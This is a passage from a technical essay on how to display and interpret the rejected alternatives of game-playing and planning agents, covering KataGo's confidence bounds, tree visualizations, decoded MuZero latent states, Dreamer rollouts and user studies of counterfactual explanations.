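But Q16 and Q4 are also mirror images, both on the fourth line from two edges, so their true values are equal and the narrow bounds wrongly indicate a difference. The margin reflects how much the evaluations vary within a branch. It doesn't account for errors that all those evaluations share, or for a branch with 1.8 million visits reaching deeper positions than one with 214,000. The error in win rate is only a little more than a tenth of a percentage point, but someone who took visit counts as a measure of quality would think Q16 far better than an equally good move.

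Shared errors can be much larger in an ordinary game. lightvector, who wrote KataGo, warns in the same discussion that the program's estimate can be off by far more than its small fluctuations suggest if it consistently misjudges whether a group of stones will survive. Every evaluation in the branch may then contain the same mistake, and more visits will narrow the margin without correcting it.

The meaning of the "LCB" label also depends on KataGo's output format. In the text output, "LCB" is in cents and includes the allowance for the score, so Q3's bound is −42.29. In the structured output for other programs, "lcb" is a win rate, and the same bound is 0.347. The log also reports every number from Black's side, even when White is to move. Low numbers are therefore good for White, and the pessimistic bound on a White move lies above its value. After a black stone on D4, for example, White's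 reply D17 has a win rate of 47.0% and a "lower" bound of 172%. D17 looks like White's best reply, but it again has only one visit. Its mirror image, R4, has two visits and a win rate of 49.5%.

KaTrain's *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs* describes a program built around KataGo that lets a player request extra analysis. One command gives the other displayed moves as many visits as the top move has, and another evaluates every legal move. The results are a better guide to whether a rejected move was good than the original search's numbers, but they don't show how the program made its choice, because they weren't available during that search.

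### Drawing the tree itself

A row of statistics covers only the first move and a single continuation. A person needs the tree to see which replies lowered a branch's value. mctx, DeepMind's library for running MuZero-style searches, includes a visualization demo. A notebook from pymdp, a library for simulating decisions under uncertainty, contains a function that uses the drawing program Graphviz to turn a finished mctx search into a diagram.

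Each box in the diagram represents a state and lists its number in the tree, the predicted reward on the way to it, the discount, the value and the visit count. Each arrow shows the action's name, Q and prior. Because reward and value are separate, a reader can tell whether the search rated an action low for its immediate result or for what came later. Leela's row and KataGo's don't separate the two. That matters little in chess or Go, where the result comes at the end, but it matters a lot in a video game. The boxes don't show the states themselves, so a reader can't tell what situation the numbers refer to.

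The drawing function adds a box and arrow for an action only if a next state exists, so unexpanded actions don't appear, even though the search has stored a prior for each. A short stub labeled with the prior would show that the action had been available. Stubs at the root would take up hardly any room for the seven actions in pymdp's example, but Go would need hundreds.

The same example prints a weight for each action. One action has a weight of 1, and the other six have weights below one in ten billion. A near-zero weight does not mean that the search ignored the action, because the example uses Gumbel MuZero, which calculates these weights from priors and values, and its tournament gives every candidate some simulations. The diagram can therefore contain well-visited branches for actions whose printed weight is practically zero.

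A text tree is simpler to produce. gymcts, a Python package for tree search in standard test environments, prints an indented tree in the terminal. According to gymcts' *Visualizations*, each node shows the action that leads there, the visit count, the average return, an upper confidence bound and the highest return of any rollout from the node. The selection rule uses the upper bound, which corresponds to Leela's Q+U. There is no prior, so the tree can't show whether the search initially favoured an action.

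The highest return is useful for a rejected action because a low average can hide one excellent continuation. If an action averages 0.1 but its best rollout reached 1.0, a successful path exists, and the search mostly failed to follow it. In an environment with chance events, however, that rollout may just have been lucky.

gymcts also colours the averages from red for low to green for high. It sets the two ends of the range by the lowest and highest values in the tree, so an action that averages 0.90 will be fully red if everything else lies between 0.90 and 0.95. Someone who glances at the colours may think that the agent avoided a disaster when it chose between two good options.

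### What the cut-offs remove

Every tool described here leaves out part of the search to keep the display readable. A full tree is hard to lay out. In *Another quick simple visualization of search trees*, Jost Triller arranged his chess trees in a circle because Graphviz left a little space between neighbouring nodes, which would have made an ordinary tree with so many nodes extremely wide at the bottom. Even pymdp's small example, with seven actions and a depth limit of three, can produce 399 boxes below the root.

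Tools most often shorten the display by keeping only the top few moves. The long KataGo log lists ten, which received 93% of all visits, but they amount to only two different moves. Four are Q16 and its equivalents in the other corners, and the other six are versions of the third-and-fourth-line move from the short log. A player who wanted to know why KataGo didn't open in the centre of the board would find nothing about it in this list.

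When several moves are equivalent, KataGo can search just one of them, which removes duplicates without losing any real alternative. In its test log *symmetry with pruning.txt*, which repeats the ten-visit search of an empty board, R16 receives seven visits, compared with four for the top move in the earlier table. Its margin is about 15 cents, compared with 43 for Q3. KataGo's structured output can also mark a move whose numbers come from its mirror image, to show that the search didn't examine it separately.

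KataGo orders moves to show which one it should play, and below first place the order is a poor guide to which rejected alternative came closest. Readers may treat it as a measure of quality because the best move comes first. In the long log, D17 is fourth and D16 seventh, although D16 has more visits (124,793 against 120,927) and a better value (−14.75 against −14.91). KataGo sorts by a "play selection value", which is usually close to the visit count but is lower than the visit count for D16.

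Tools also often hide unvisited moves, and gymcts' *Tree Visualization* lists this as the default. In the discussion of the long log, xela says that Lizzie, a graphical interface for Go programs, has a button for showing priors but shows them only for moves with at least one visit. The hidden moves are exactly the ones rejected on their prior alone. Users have to give the Go program a separate command to see those priors. xela recommends checking them before a long search because they indicate how long a move will have to wait. Another participant ran 1.2 million simulations and found that every point on the third and fourth lines received at least eleven simulations before any other point did.

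Limiting the depth instead keeps the rejected action visible but removes the evidence against it. gymcts draws two levels by default. Its documentation uses FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal at least six moves from the start without falling into a hole. A two-level tree drawn from the start can show an action with a low average, but it can't show any successful path or any hole more than two moves away. The user can choose another node as the top of the drawing and follow a branch down a few levels at a time. The example code also keeps the tree after each move, so the user can return to earlier decisions once the agent has finished.

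### When two routes lead to the same position

A tree drawing treats each position as if only one route led to it. In chess, White can play e4 and Nf3 in either order, and Black can do the same with e5 and Nc6. As Czech and colleagues illustrate, these four move orders lead to the same position, so a tree contains four copies of it, each with its own visits and value. A rejected move may look weak in one copy because the search found its strengths in another.

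The program merges the copies, turning the tree into a graph where a position can have several parents. It keeps a value and a visit count for each move and for the position the move leads to. In one example, two moves from different positions lead to the same position. The first move has 42 visits and a value of 0.4, and the second has 7 visits and a value of 0.2. The shared position has 49 visits and, from the point of view of the player who moved there, a value of 0.4. A display that printed only the move's own numbers would show 0.2 for the second move, although the search had already produced a better estimate.

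The program corrects this the next time a simulation passes through. If the two values differ by more than 0.01, it sends a correction up the tree without using the network to evaluate a new position. So a visit in such a graph doesn't always mean the search examined another position.

KataGo has combined equivalent move sequences in this way since version 1.11.0, with special treatment for the rules of Go that forbid repeating a position. Its structured output therefore gives two visit counts for each move. The first is the number of visits to the position that the move leads to. The second, "edge visits", is the number of visits the search would give the move from the current position. A rejected move can have a high first count because the search reached the same position by another order of moves, so only the edge visits indicate how much the search favoured the move from the current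 position.

A tool that draws the graph as a tree must either repeat a shared position under each parent or show it under only one. If the tool repeats the position, the same simulations appear several times, and the branches seem to contain more work than the search did. If it shows the position under one parent, a rejected alternative can lose its entire continuation, because the drawing places that continuation under the move the agent played.

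## How can a MuZero tree be shown when its nodes are vectors?

The boxes in pymdp's search diagram show values and visit counts but no picture of the situation they refer to. A program that draws AlphaZero's tree can add a picture of each position by replaying the moves on a board. This also works for MuZero if the program has the rules of the game, but the boards then show where the moves really lead, while MuZero's search used latent states, which are vectors that its networks predicted. To show what those vectors contained, researchers have to add a decoder, and the reader then has to rely on the decoder as well as the search.

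### What training requires of a latent state

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe three learned functions in MuZero. The representation network encodes what the agent observes, the dynamics network predicts the next latent state and reward, and the prediction network supplies the prior and the value estimate.

The representation network runs once per search, on the real observation. The dynamics network then produces every node below the root by *unrolling*, taking its own last output as the next input. Nothing corrects these outputs, so a mistake in one latent state can affect the whole branch below it.

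For training, the program picks a stretch of a stored game, encodes the first observation, and unrolls the dynamics network through the five actions the agent really took next. At each step it compares three predictions with the record:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large network weights

Training fits the predicted reward to the reward the agent received, and the predicted policy to the share of search visits each move received at that point in the game. In board games, it fits the predicted value to the final result. In Atari games, it fits the value to the points collected over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows.

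No term in MuZero's loss compares a latent state with a board or a screen. The networks can therefore drop any detail that doesn't help predict the policy, value or reward, and encode the rest in any way. If someone shuffled the numbers in every latent state the same way and rewired the networks to match, the predictions and the loss would stay the same. Two MuZero agents that play identically may use completely different vectors, and a decoder trained for one would then produce nonsense for the other.

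### Two paths through the same episode

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues examined the vectors directly in MountainCar, a problem small enough to map completely. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to climb the hill on the right. Position and velocity describe the situation fully, so the researchers could run the whole range of situations through the representation network. Each latent state had four numbers. To draw these states, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the first three components. They report that these account for about 90% of the variation.

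The plot shows the flat map of positions and velocities as a bent and stretched sheet, with low-value situations at one end and high-value ones at the other. Two situations with almost the same position and velocity can lie far apart on it if the car is about to reach the top in one and about to slip back in the other. Distance in such a plot reflects how hard it is to get from one situation to the other, so two branches that end far apart may lead to situations that would look alike on a screen.

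The researchers then drew one successful episode as two paths. For the first, they encoded every real observation. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and unrolled the dynamics network through the same actions. The paths separated repeatedly across experiments, with the unrolled one running through a different region of the latent space, so the dynamics network was not predicting exactly the vectors that the encoder produced. Even so, de Vries and Voskuil report that the values along the two paths stayed similar. The dynamics network had in effect developed its own way of encoding predicted situations, which the prediction network could still use.

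In a MuZero tree, the encoder produces the root and the dynamics network produces every other node. A decoder trained only on encoded observations could therefore fail when used to draw the nodes below the root, even where the predictions are good.

The researchers published an interactive version of these plots for MountainCar and found it more informative than static images. It shows the geometry of the latent space in three dimensions, which here capture most of each four-number vector. They don't recommend the method for Atari games, whose latent states are too complex for a three-dimensional picture to show much.

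### Two added losses

Researchers have added two terms to MuZero's training to make its latent states easier to interpret:

total loss = MuZero's loss + λ_d · (decoder loss) + λ_c · (consistency loss)

The weights λ_d and λ_c set how much each term counts. The *decoder loss* is the difference between the real observation k steps ahead and the picture the decoder makes from the latent state after k steps of unrolling, summed over k. It trains the networks to keep the information needed to make a picture. The *consistency loss* is the difference between that unrolled latent state and the one the encoder produces from the real observation k steps ahead. It brings the two states closer, so that a vector means roughly the same thing at the root and deeper in the tree, but it doesn't produce a picture by itself.

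de Vries and colleagues tested each term separately. They let the consistency loss adjust only the dynamics network on predicted steps, because otherwise both networks could satisfy it by giving every situation the same vector. In MountainCar, both terms sped up learning, the consistency loss more so, though every version reached the same final performance. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, neither helped. The consistency loss also brought the two paths in the plots close together.

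They also "blindfolded" the agents by giving them real observations only at intervals, so the agents had to act on predicted latent states in between. All versions still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps. Only a version with the consistency loss and four-number latent states still did so with gaps of up to 200 steps. These results come from a single run, and the researchers describe MuZero as unstable to train, so the exact ranking may not replicate.

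### Decoded pictures in five games

Guei and colleagues applied the two losses to larger problems, training agents for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The board-game agents used only the decoder loss, with a weight of 1. The Atari agents needed a decoder-loss weight of 25 and the consistency loss as well.

Because the decoder trains together with the agent, the tree comes from a modified MuZero. Guei and colleagues therefore compared each agent with one trained without a decoder. For Go and Gomoku, they fixed the rating of the agent without a decoder at 1,000 and ran 200 games.

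| Game | Score with decoder | Score without | Decoded picture of the current situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | stones correct |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | mostly correct, some stray blurred stones |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | ball missing |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,529 | 3,733 | moving figures unclear |
| Pong | 19.65 | 20.07 | ball blurred |

A lead of 89 rating points corresponds to winning about 62% of games, but it's probably not evidence that a decoder improves play. When the researchers varied the two weights in Go, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 without any trend. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that the decoder ruins the agent, which is what someone studying the tree needs to know.

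For the pictures in the table, the decoder only has to recover what the encoder has just put into the vector, so no prediction is involved. When the network is unrolled, the decoded Go and Gomoku boards stay accurate for a few steps but are blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, mistakes appear sooner, mostly in small or moving things such as the paddle, the ghosts and the score. When the researchers unrolled whole games from the first position, the decoded boards still broadly followed the real game. The Atari pictures did so only if the unrolling started five steps before the position shown, which is as far as the network is unrolled in training.

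The decoder was also less accurate on positions typical of the first training games, which a strong agent no longer reaches. It showed blurred stones in the wrong places on the boards and left out bricks and ghosts in the Atari games. In both board games, the errors were larger on the second player's moves than on the first player's. A tree alternates between the players, so every other level may be somewhat less reliable.

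The missing ball in Breakout is a good reason not to take the pictures literally. The agent must be using some information about where the ball is, because it couldn't average 359 points without returning it repeatedly. But the ball covers only a few of the picture's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the decoder's training loss. The pictures also depend on how the training losses are weighted. With a decoder weight of 15 or less, most of the Breakout pictures were wrong, and adding the consistency loss made them much clearer.

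### A decoded tree

Guei and colleagues used the decoder to draw part of a Gomoku search tree, with two small boards in every node. The left board shows the real position after the moves on that branch, with the latest move marked. The right board shows the decoded latent state. Each node also shows its policy probability and its value from Black's side.

In the five legal positions, the right board matches the left one. The other five positions could not occur in a game, but the tree can include them because MuZero checks the rules only at the root. In one, a stone is placed on an occupied point. In the other four, play continues after Black has won, and in one of these White also completes a row of five. The decoded boards for all five are blurry, which the researchers take as a sign that the network is unfamiliar with such situations.

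The value, however, hardly reacts to White's late row of five. To see if this was typical, Guei and colleagues unrolled the network to the end of 500 games and continued for another 100 steps in each. The value agreed with the real result for about ten steps past the end, then became unreliable. MuZero's training may explain why the value initially holds after a game ends. Schrittwieser and colleagues treat the end of a game as a state that no action can leave, so they train the network to keep predicting the same result there.

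Such *beyond-terminal nodes* become more common near the end of a game and in larger searches, since the program has few real moves left to try. If a rejected move leads to a forced loss in four moves, many of the visits to its branch may come from simulations that continued past the loss and returned the same bad result each time. These simulations raise the visit count without adding further evidence from play. A tool could grey out these nodes, but if it deleted them, the visit counts on the remaining branches would no longer add up.

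### Averages and longer searches

The search compares averages over branches, so an error in one latent state matters less if other errors cancel it. Guei and colleagues tested this on recorded games by averaging the values of N successive unrolled states and comparing the result with the average of the network's values for the real positions. In the board games, an N of 15 is about as deep as the tree gets with 400 simulations.

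In Go, single unrolled values became less accurate with more steps, but averages over 15 or 30 values had much smaller errors, probably because some values were too high and others too low. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made hardly any difference, because the unrolled values were consistently off in the same direction. KataGo's confidence bounds can't detect this kind of shared error either, and more visits won't remove it.

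This test measures error against the network's own value for the real position. If the network gives a position the same wrong value however it reaches it, the measured error is zero. The recorded games also contain only moves that the agent played, so the result gives little information about the branches it rejected.

Longer searches helped in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already gets close to the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that scores over all 57 Atari games levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell slightly. KaTrain's method of giving the other moves more visits is therefore riskier with such an agent. The extra simulations go deeper into states that the network predicts badly, so they may give a rejected action a less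 accurate value than the original short search did.

### The branches with the least training data

A stored game contains one action for each situation, and MuZero's loss covers only the rewards and values that followed that action. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) measured how this affects the model's predictions for other actions. He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents each for CartPole and Lunar Lander and 20 for Breakout. From states that the agents reached, they ran every sequence of four actions (eight in CartPole) in both the real environment and the learned model, and compared the total rewards.

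The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This held in all three environments and at every stage of training, and the pattern seemed to strengthen as training went on. The researchers also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another, and each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models badly misjudged the better policies the agent learned later, so a longer search in such a model might not have found them.

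To see how much this matters for planning, He and colleagues replaced the policy network's prior with equal probabilities for all actions, so that the search could follow any branch. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts, to test the model by itself. This search worked when the true environment served as the model, but with MuZero's model it did much worse in CartPole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the prior helped a lot. A check in CartPole showed that it did so by keeping the search on sequences whose rewards the model predicted more accurately.

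The prior saves simulations, but in MuZero a low prior also tends to make an action's value estimate less reliable. It usually means that the agent has rarely taken the action recently, so the model has had little data from which to learn where the action leads. It also keeps the visit count small, which leaves few values to average. A rejected branch is likely to have both problems, yet the display formats its value the same way as the chosen action's.

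The model's predictions should be more accurate for close runners-up than for actions the search rarely visited, at least early in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues' Atari agents choose their training actions at random in proportion to the visit counts. In the 100-simulation example, where A had 81 visits and B had 17, such an agent would take B 17% of the time and learn what follows. In the last quarter of training, the program raises the counts to the fourth power before sampling, and B's share drops to about 0.2%. The model can also learn an action's effects from other situations. An agent that has often gone left in Ms. Pac-Man has some basis for predicting what happens if it goes left at a junction where it usually goes right.

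He and colleagues studied plain MuZero and warn against extending the result to agents with extra losses, such as Guei and colleagues' agents with decoders. They suggest that such losses might help the model generalise when data is scarce, but didn't test this.

Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, provides more direct evidence by changing the training data and measuring the effect on alternatives. The task is to push a T-shaped block onto a target. The model, a small latent planner that samples whole action sequences instead of growing a tree, learned from 206 demonstrations. For a second version, Pandya went back to every fourth recorded state, randomly altered the next eight actions, and ran them in the simulator, which produced 6,013 extra branches.

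Both versions predicted the results of the demonstrated actions about equally well. For random actions, the version with extra branches misplaced the block by 7.1 pixels on average after ten steps. The version without them misplaced it by 14.8, slightly worse than assuming that the agent had done nothing. Pandya also had both versions rank the same 256 candidate sequences in 1,911 states. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the simulator's and 0 means no relation, the extra branches raised the agreement from 0.49 to 0.80. A display of the rejected plans from the version without extra branches would have put many of them in the wrong order. Adding the branches requires a simulator that can restart from a stored state, which is available for a game but not for a physical robot.

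### When the picture and the value disagree

A serious objection to decoded trees is that the pictures play no part in the choice. MuZero's value comes from the prediction network, which takes the vector as input and does not use the decoder's output. Other latent planners also choose without decoded pictures. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes planners that rank candidates only by the distance between each candidate's predicted final latent state and the latent state of a goal image.

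Some nodes have blurred pictures but good values, such as the Gomoku nodes past the end of the game. Blur can also come from the decoder alone. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trains a decoder on latent states from a finished model and shows its picture of one example at several points in the decoder's training. The picture gets steadily clearer, although the model doesn't change.

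Clear pictures with wrong values must occur as well, since AlphaZero's value estimates can be wrong even though its boards are always exact. A sharp board is therefore not a good reason to trust the value beside it. How often clear pictures have wrong values in a decoded MuZero tree is harder to say, because Guei and colleagues plot the errors in pictures and in values separately.

But a display can help show which part of the agent caused a mistake. In a game with known rules, a tool can set up the real position after a rejected move, encode it, and print the resulting value next to the one from the tree. Suppose the value is 0.3 in the tree and 0.8 for the encoded position. The dynamics network has then probably predicted the wrong position, and the decoded board may show the error, such as a missing stone. If both values are 0.3 but the move wins, the prediction network has valued the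 position incorrectly, and the decoded board will probably look fine.

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check for pictures. Its agent plans in latent states of 192 numbers, and the decoder was trained afterwards, so it can't have changed the agent. The paper shows three rows of images: the real frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the decoded predictions. Any difference between the first two rows is the decoder's error, and any further difference between the second and third is the world model's.

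In one episode, the agent must pass through a doorway between two rooms. The first two rows agree, so the decoder is reliable there. The predicted row shows the agent stuck at the wall, while the real agent goes through the door and finishes 15.5 pixels from the goal, just inside the limit of 16. Someone who saw only the predicted row would conclude that the plan had failed. In a block-pushing task, the second row is already blurry, and Bansal and colleagues advise using those pictures to locate the block and ignoring fine texture.

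The first row needs real frames, which normally exist only for the action the agent took. Getting them for a rejected action means restoring the environment to the moment of choice and trying that action instead. Without a simulator, the viewer sees only the predicted row for rejected actions, and the model is likely to be least accurate on those branches.

LePlanner drafts one plan and revises it three times rather than comparing branches, so the alternatives to its final plan are its earlier drafts. Bansal and colleagues decode the predicted end point of each draft. In the two-room task, the predicted distance to the goal falls from 1.30 in the first draft to 1.19, 0.34 and finally 0.19, and the decoded agent moves visibly closer.

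### Planning with readable predictions

Pandya's model avoids the objection because its planner chooses plans using values that people can read. A linear function converts each latent state into the positions and velocity of the agent and the block, and the planner calculates its score from these numbers. The predicted outline of the block therefore shows what the planner compared. In one of Pandya's examples, two versions of the model each choose a plan from the same 256 candidates, and the outlines show that neither plan moves the block. One plan scores better only because it brings the agent closer to the block, which a reader couldn't tell from the score alone.

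Readable predictions can still be wrong. Even with the extra branches in its training data, the model predicted that the chosen plans would bring 10.9 pixels of progress on average, but they brought 1.2. Choosing the highest-scoring of 256 plans favours those that the model scores too highly, so the chosen plan's lead over the rejected ones is probably exaggerated too. When Pandya kept the model's candidate plans but scored them in the simulator, the share of the target that the agent covered rose by 12.2 percentage points.

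The readable numbers also depend on the model's input. Pandya supplies the true positions along with the camera image, and coverage fell by about 42 points without them. The design therefore doesn't yet solve the problem for an agent like MuZero in Atari games, which receives only the screen.

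## What can be shown of an agent that grows no tree when it acts?

MuZero and Pandya's planner both compare possible futures when they choose an action, so those comparisons can be recorded, even when they are hard to interpret. Dreamer makes its comparisons during training and then acts on its policy alone, an approach that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls *background planning*. A display for such an agent can only use what its networks still output when it acts, or compute something new.

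### How Dreamer learns from imagined rollouts

In DreamerV3, the 2023 version, the latent state has two parts, one that carries the history and one that the program samples at random to represent the current input. At each step of an imagined rollout, the world model predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues, without producing an image. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the previous version, says that predicting latent states without producing images makes it possible to run 2,500 rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor.

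The program then works backwards through the rollout and calculates a return R for each step:

R_t = r_t + γ · c_t · ((1 − λ) · v_t + λ · R_{t+1})

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's value estimate, γ is the discount of 0.997, and c is 1 until the episode ends. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the return relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic. At the last step the return is the critic's value, so events beyond the rollout's 16 steps affect the return only through the critic's estimate.

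The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns from the difference between the return and the critic's value. Suppose the actor is equally likely to run or jump, running leads to a return of 0.3 and jumping to 0.7. A well-trained critic values the situation at 0.5, the average of the two. After a rollout that begins with a jump, the difference is +0.2, so training makes jumping more likely. The program compares each action with the average of what the actor would do, and never compares jumping with running directly. Even a complete log of training might therefore not contain the comparison between two particular actions that a viewer wants to see.

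Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer 4's policy using only the sign of the difference between an imagined action's return and the critic's value, so an action that beats the critic's value by 0.02 counts as much as one that beats it by 0.2. They chose this method to give all tasks equal weight even when the sizes of their returns differ. As a result, a large gap between two action probabilities doesn't have to mean a large gap in predicted returns.

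### What remains at the moment of choice

DreamerV3 chooses each action with a single pass through its actor, so it has no expanded or dropped branches to recover. Three things can still be shown.

The action probabilities are the most direct thing to show, because the agent chooses its action from them. Sampling complicates the explanation. The agent will sometimes take an action with a probability of only 10%, so the alternative that a viewer asks about may have been more likely than the action taken. In that case, the correct answer to "why not the other?" is that the agent picked this action by chance.

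In Minecraft, the probabilities can be hard to interpret. Dreamer 4's policy gives a separate probability for each of 23 keys and buttons and a distribution over 121 mouse movements, which allows about a billion combined actions. The separate probabilities fit on a screen, but each one covers only a twentieth of a second. Walking around a lake takes several hundred such actions in a row, so if someone asks why the agent didn't do it, no single set of probabilities describes that choice. The agent may not make larger choices itself. In the diamond test, a fixed sequence of prompts determines which item Dreamer 4 goes for next, so the answer to "why is it looking for iron instead of coal?" may be in the prompt list.

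The display can also show the critic's value, although the actor doesn't use it when choosing an action. The critic rates the situation as a whole and doesn't give each action a separate value. To get a value for jumping, a tool has to predict the state after a jump with the world model and then apply the critic to that prediction. Because the critic predicts a distribution of returns, a small histogram would show whether a value of 0.5 comes from a certain return of 0.5 or an even gamble between 0 and 1.

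Dreamer 4 allows a third comparison, between the trained policy and a frozen copy of its earlier self. Hafner and colleagues first train the policy to imitate recorded human play, then freeze a copy and penalise the policy for moving away from it during imagination training. Printing the two sets of probabilities side by side would show which actions the imagined rollouts made more or less likely. If an action has a low probability in both, imitation is enough to explain the low probability, and perhaps no imagined rollout ever counted against the action. Such an action resembles a move in AlphaZero's tree with a low prior and no visits.

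Dreamer 4's behavior would leave plenty to explain. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and reached diamonds in 0.7%.

### Rollouts made on request

A tool can also go back to the latent state at the moment of choice, feed in an action the agent didn't take, let the actor continue from there and decode the result. With Dreamer 4, a person can choose the actions instead. Its world model produces 21 frames a second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game. Hafner and colleagues had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. They also trained the model on robot videos, and operators used it to steer a simulated arm that picked up objects and turned over a bowl.

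The agent didn't compute such a rollout before acting, and it would have acted the same way if the tool had never made one. Presenting the rollout as an option the agent considered and rejected would therefore be misleading. The viewer also chooses which alternative to try, how long to hold it, how later actions are selected and when to stop, so two viewers with the same question could get rollouts that end differently.

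The rollout shows what the world model predicts now, which can support a guess about training. If the alternative leads to a fall into lava, similar rollouts during training may have lowered its probability. This guess is better founded for Dreamer 4 than for DreamerV3. Dreamer 4's world model stays frozen during imagination training, but DreamerV3's keeps changing while the actor learns, so an early rollout may have predicted something quite different. If the rollout predicts a better outcome for the alternative than for the action the agent took, either the policy or the world model could be wrong, and trying the alternative in the real environment is the way to find out.

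*DreamTest* (2026) uses requested rollouts for testing instead of explanation. It adapts a Dreamer-style world model to start from a proposed set-up of the environment and predict whether a trained agent would fail there. The model also predicts the agent's actions, so a predicted failure could come from a wrong prediction of what the agent would do. That's acceptable for finding candidates to test, but an explanation of a single decision would then depend on a prediction of the agent's behaviour as well as of the environment.

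"What if it had gone left?" can also mean two things. Suppose a car changes lanes and the driver ahead then brakes. A fresh rollout for staying in lane starts before the braking and may or may not include it. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reserves the word counterfactual for a prediction that first infers the hidden causes of what was observed and then replays them with a different action, so the driver ahead brakes either way. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) build world models that make counterfactual predictions in this sense, and use them in training to separate the effect of an action from luck. They find such models easier to learn when the surroundings are harder to predict than the changes an action makes. The replay is the better display for judging whether the lane change caused the trouble, but the fresh rollout is more useful for understanding the choice,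 since the agent couldn't have known that the other driver would brake.

### Chosen and unchosen outcomes side by side

Two research groups have run user studies on displays of alternatives for agents that don't search when they act. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which it demonstrates on a highway driving agent. A green car follows the agent's chosen action, and a red outline shows where the car would have gone with the agent's second-best action. After that one forced action, the red outline follows the agent's own policy, for seven steps in all. The highway simulator computes both paths, so they are actual outcomes in that environment rather than predictions from a learned world model.

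The agents differed in how much reward they got for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. For each agent, participants watched four situations and then judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized. One group saw only COViz, another saw bars that split the agent's value estimate into the three rewards, and a third saw both. The first study also had a fourth group, which saw only ordinary clips of the agent driving.

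| Display | Study 1 (115 people, one display each) | Study 2 (49 people, all three displays) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 0.31 correct | not included |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than either display alone in both studies, while COViz and the bars didn't differ significantly. Apparently, neither seeing where an alternative leads nor seeing the numbers is enough to tell why the agent rejected it. Amitai and colleagues describe each display alone as better than guessing, but if every question had two possible answers, as their sample question does, guessing would score 0.50 and only the combination would beat it. In the second study, though, 57% of participants ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last.

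The choice of moments also mattered. Amitai and colleagues first chose moments when the agent's value estimates for its best and second-best actions were far apart. At these moments the agent tended to undo the forced action at once, so the two films were almost identical. They switched to moments after which the two futures ended in states with very different values. This gave viewers a difference to see, but such moments are unusual, and when they sampled typical ones instead, viewers using COViz alone did not always do better than guessing. They suggest forcing a whole sequence of alternative actions. In Minecraft, where one action lasts a twentieth of a second, this would be almost unavoidable.

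*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds to DreamerV3 a *reverse world model* trained on the same experience played backwards. It takes an action and the state that followed, and predicts the state before. When a user says what the agent should have done, the reverse model produces a picture of a situation in which the agent would have done it. COViz instead shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the same situation.

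The 70 participants watched agents fail to make coffee by a fictional recipe in a small grid world. In each of four scenarios, someone had removed, moved or blocked an object, and participants identified the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw the reverse model's picture next to each snapshot.

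They identified the change 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the other 33. Guessing would give about 6%. The gap was largest when an essential object had moved (86% against 33%). When the missing object wasn't essential to the recipe, 27% got it right with the pictures and 3% without. The explanation group also reported more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the other group.

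These effects are large, but the task suited the method. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one unchanging environment so that it would fail when something moved. A reverse model trained on the same data will tend to reproduce the environment as it was before the change, so participants may have found the answer by comparing two pictures, without learning much about the policy. In a fairer test of understanding, participants would predict what the agent does in a new layout.

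### Agents that sample plans when they act

Other agents with learned world models compare futures when choosing an action, but without growing a tree. They draw many complete action sequences at random, score each in the world model and shift their sampling towards the best. The usual procedure is the *cross-entropy method*, which *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets out line by line. One round with a single steering action and six candidates shows how the method rejects alternatives.

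The planner starts with a bell curve that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and draws six actions from it. The world model predicts how far each would leave the robot from its goal:

| Candidate action | Predicted distance to the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 2.6 | dropped |
| −0.6 | 1.8 | dropped |
| −0.1 | 1.3 | dropped |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | dropped |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | kept |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | kept |

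The planner keeps the best two and fits a new bell curve to them, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.35. It draws the next six candidates from this curve. The value 0.5 could turn up again, since it's about two standard deviations from the mean, but −1.4 is more than seven away and won't. After one round, the planner has effectively stopped sampling hard left turns based on a single try, though nothing marks them as rejected.

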